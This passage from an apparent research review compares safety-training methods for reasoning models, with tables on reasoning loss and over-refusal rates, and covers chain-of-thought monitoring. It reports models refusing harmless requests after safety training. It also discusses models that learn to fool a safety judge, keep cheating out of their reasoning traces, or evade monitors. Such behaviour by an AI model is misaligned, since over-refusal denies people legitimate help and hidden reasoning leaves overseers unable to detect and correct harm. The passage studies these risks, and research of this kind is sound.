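| Change in average reasoning score, in points | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −5.51 | −2.04 | −0.40 |
| ThinkSafe | −2.54 | −0.57 | −1.91 |
| GRPO | −2.76 | −2.76 | −0.93 |
| On-policy self-distillation | −2.30 | −0.73 | −0.59 |
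| OPSA | −2.85 | −1.10 | −0.99 |
| EOPSA | −1.06 | −0.36 | +0.05 |

The two Qwen3 models lost more reasoning ability with either GRPO or OPSA than with ThinkSafe, but the only large difference was about two points, for GRPO on Qwen3-4B. Scores on single tests often varied by one to three points between runs, so the smallest differences mean little. The results do not refute *RL's Razor*, because the methods reached different levels of safety. A fair test would compare models at equal safety and measure how far each had moved from the original model.

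On-policy safety training can also cause larger losses in reasoning performance. Consistency training lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points, even though Han and colleagues trained the model on its own rollouts. Replacing EOPSA's teacher with the updated student during training also made reasoning worse. If the training target moves away from the original model, on-policy training will move the trained model away too.

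The teacher's target can also include changes unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student. It classified 71% of these tokens as irrelevant to safety. Some were punctuation or common words, and in other cases the teacher and student preferred the same token with different confidence.

Leaving such tokens out of the loss reduced the tax. On Qwen3-1.7B, distillation on every token lowered the average score on MATH-500 and a coding test from 62.3% to 60.5%. Training only on positions where the teacher's predictions shifted toward the user's intent left this average at 62.1%. But training only on punctuation and common words still raised the share of safe responses from 54% to 76%. A change in probability at a comma can alter what comes next, so a classifier that looks at individual words cannot fully separate safety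 from style.

EOPSA also reduced reasoning performance only slightly in larger models. Reasoning scores fell by 0.5 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.3 points for Qwen3-32B, while the models' shares of safe responses rose from 80% and 74%, respectively, to above 99%. Over-refusal rose from below 2% to about 7% in both models.

### The judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever the judge rewards, including responses the judge rewards by mistake. Using the same judge to select a fixed set of training examples also admits some bad responses, but it does not reward the model for finding more of them.

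A common form of the reinforcement learning objective maximises the judge's score $R$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. Its solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 95% of a model's responses to a request are proper refusals that score 0.85, and 5% contain disguised harm that the judge wrongly scores at 0.95. A filter that accepts both kinds leaves the harmful share at 5%. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in Lee and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a harmful response by $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, which raises the harmful share to 39%. This is only an illustration, because GRPO rescales the scores and training stops before reaching the optimum, but it explains why a small, consistent scoring error matters more in reinforcement learning than in filtering.

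A model that learns to fool the judge used in training may look safe in tests scored by the same judge. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 to select ThinkSafe's examples, provide GRPO's safety reward and score test responses for harm. GRPO's poor score on Qwen3-0.6B suggests that the model had not learned to fool the judge, and that insufficient or ineffective training was the more likely problem.

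Lee and colleagues also replaced Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard when selecting ThinkSafe's examples. The combined failure rate changed by about one point or less on all seven models. For most of them, the original guard rejected less than 5% of the responses, so replacing it could hardly change the training data. Llama-Guard-3 still scored the tests, so they would not detect errors that both guards make.

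A model can get a high score from a safety judge simply by refusing every request. In Lee and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the reward for harmless requests also covered only safety and format, so a refusal could get full marks. Within the objective, only the penalty for departing from the original model discouraged such refusals. In *EOPSA*, GPT-4o scored the responses to harmless requests separately, but over-refusal still rose.

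| Over-refusal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| GRPO | 13.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| STAR-1 | 22.8% | 13.2% | 29.2% |

These rates come from harmless questions that sound dangerous, and they count answers with unnecessary warnings. They would be much lower on ordinary questions. STAR-1, which used no reinforcement learning, did worst, so a judge's reward is only one possible cause of over-refusal. Its 1,000 training examples all respond to harmful requests, whereas the other methods in the table also trained on harmless ones.

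Distillation needs no judge during training, but the student can pick up the teacher's faults. OPSA's results showed that a teacher with a strong instruction to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. The student can also become safer than the teacher. In EOPSA, the students' safety gain was 137% of the gain from the teacher's instruction on Qwen3-1.7B, and 103% on Qwen3-4B.

### Can people still trust the trace?

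A reasoning trace can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

Safety training could weaken this protection. If a judge penalises unsafe thoughts in the trace, the model can improve its score by no longer having them, or by still acting on them without writing them down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), citing Baker et al. (2025), warns that training directly on traces may make them a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. It also notes that such training could teach models to reason more safely, and calls for more research on the trade-off.

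The risk that a model learns to conceal its reasoning probably depends on the task. If a model hides a plan to help with a theft and then writes out the instructions, a judge that reads the answer can still penalise it, so hiding the plan brings no reward. But if an agent's report looks fine and only the trace reveals that it cheated, the agent can earn a higher score by keeping the evidence out of the trace while it continues to cheat. Most of the safety experiments so far concern refusals, where a model gains less from concealment.

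Reasoning traces can score higher because the reasoning is safer or because unsafe reasoning is better hidden. Either could explain why DeepSeek-R1's traces scored much higher after SAVeR² training. To tell which happened, researchers would need to test whether the traces still predict the model's behaviour when it does something wrong.

Scoring only the answer reduces the pressure on the trace but may not remove it. The same parameters usually produce the answer and the trace, so training a model to write answers that look good may also make its traces look good. Developers may also use traces to find tasks on which a model cheats and then fix those tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that, over several training runs, this could favour models whose cheating does not show in their traces.

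OpenAI reported that it had accidentally scored reasoning traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but they could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid scoring traces because it expects that enough pressure on them would eventually damage monitorability.

Two OpenAI studies seem to disagree about how reinforcement learning in general affects *controllability*, a model's ability to change what its trace shows when asked. A model might also use this ability to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and as they reasoned for longer. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning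 and model-generated training data can increase controllability. The effect may depend on the kind of training. If the November finding extends to safety demonstrations, ThinkSafe would also risk increasing controllability, because a model writes all its examples.

Safety training is only one possible cause of less informative traces. The November study also found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with prediction accuracy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested,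 some faster than expected. A fair test of safety training would therefore compare the same model before and after that training.

Further training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace $z$ for being informative about the model's own output $y$. For a given request $x$, the usual measure of this is the mutual information,

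$$I(z; y \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, z),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a model complies with a request half the time, its decision is uncertain by 1 bit. Traces that always reveal the decision carry the full bit, while traces that leave a 10% chance of guessing wrong carry about 0.53 bits.

The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers tested it on three models whose traces they had made less informative by training for shorter traces, training to evade a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage. These better predictions suggest that the method did not mainly teach models to put the same information in a code that people cannot read, although that is possible in principle.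 Training for short traces saves computation but, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* points out, can remove information a monitor needs.

### What the extra cost buys

Whether on-policy training is worthwhile depends heavily on the model. In *EOPSA*'s tests of Qwen3-4B, 93.0% of responses to harmful requests were safe after ThinkSafe, 94.2% after on-policy self-distillation and 95.1% after GRPO. GRPO's safety score was about two points higher than ThinkSafe's, but the model lost about two more points on reasoning and refused more than twice as many harmless requests. For a model like this, which refuses reliably when told to, it makes sense to start with ThinkSafe's approach of training on fixed data the model wrote itself.

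On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same methods reached 70.4%, 75.6% and 85.4%. GRPO scored 15 points higher than ThinkSafe and lost slightly less reasoning ability, but its over-refusal rate was four points higher. Llama-Guard supplied part of GRPO's reward and also scored these tests, so GRPO's true advantage may be smaller.

When fixed data is too weak, a token-level teacher can be an alternative. OPSA's teacher, with its more carefully chosen instruction, raised the same model's safety to 93.4%, but over-refusal reached 12.6%. Such training takes little compute because the rollouts are short, so developers can try several instructions and test each for over-refusal.

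Reinforcement learning is most useful when no available teacher responds well enough, because a judge only has to recognise a good response. For ordinary refusals, the judge probably does not need to score the reasoning trace, since RECAP worked well with a judge that saw only the answer.
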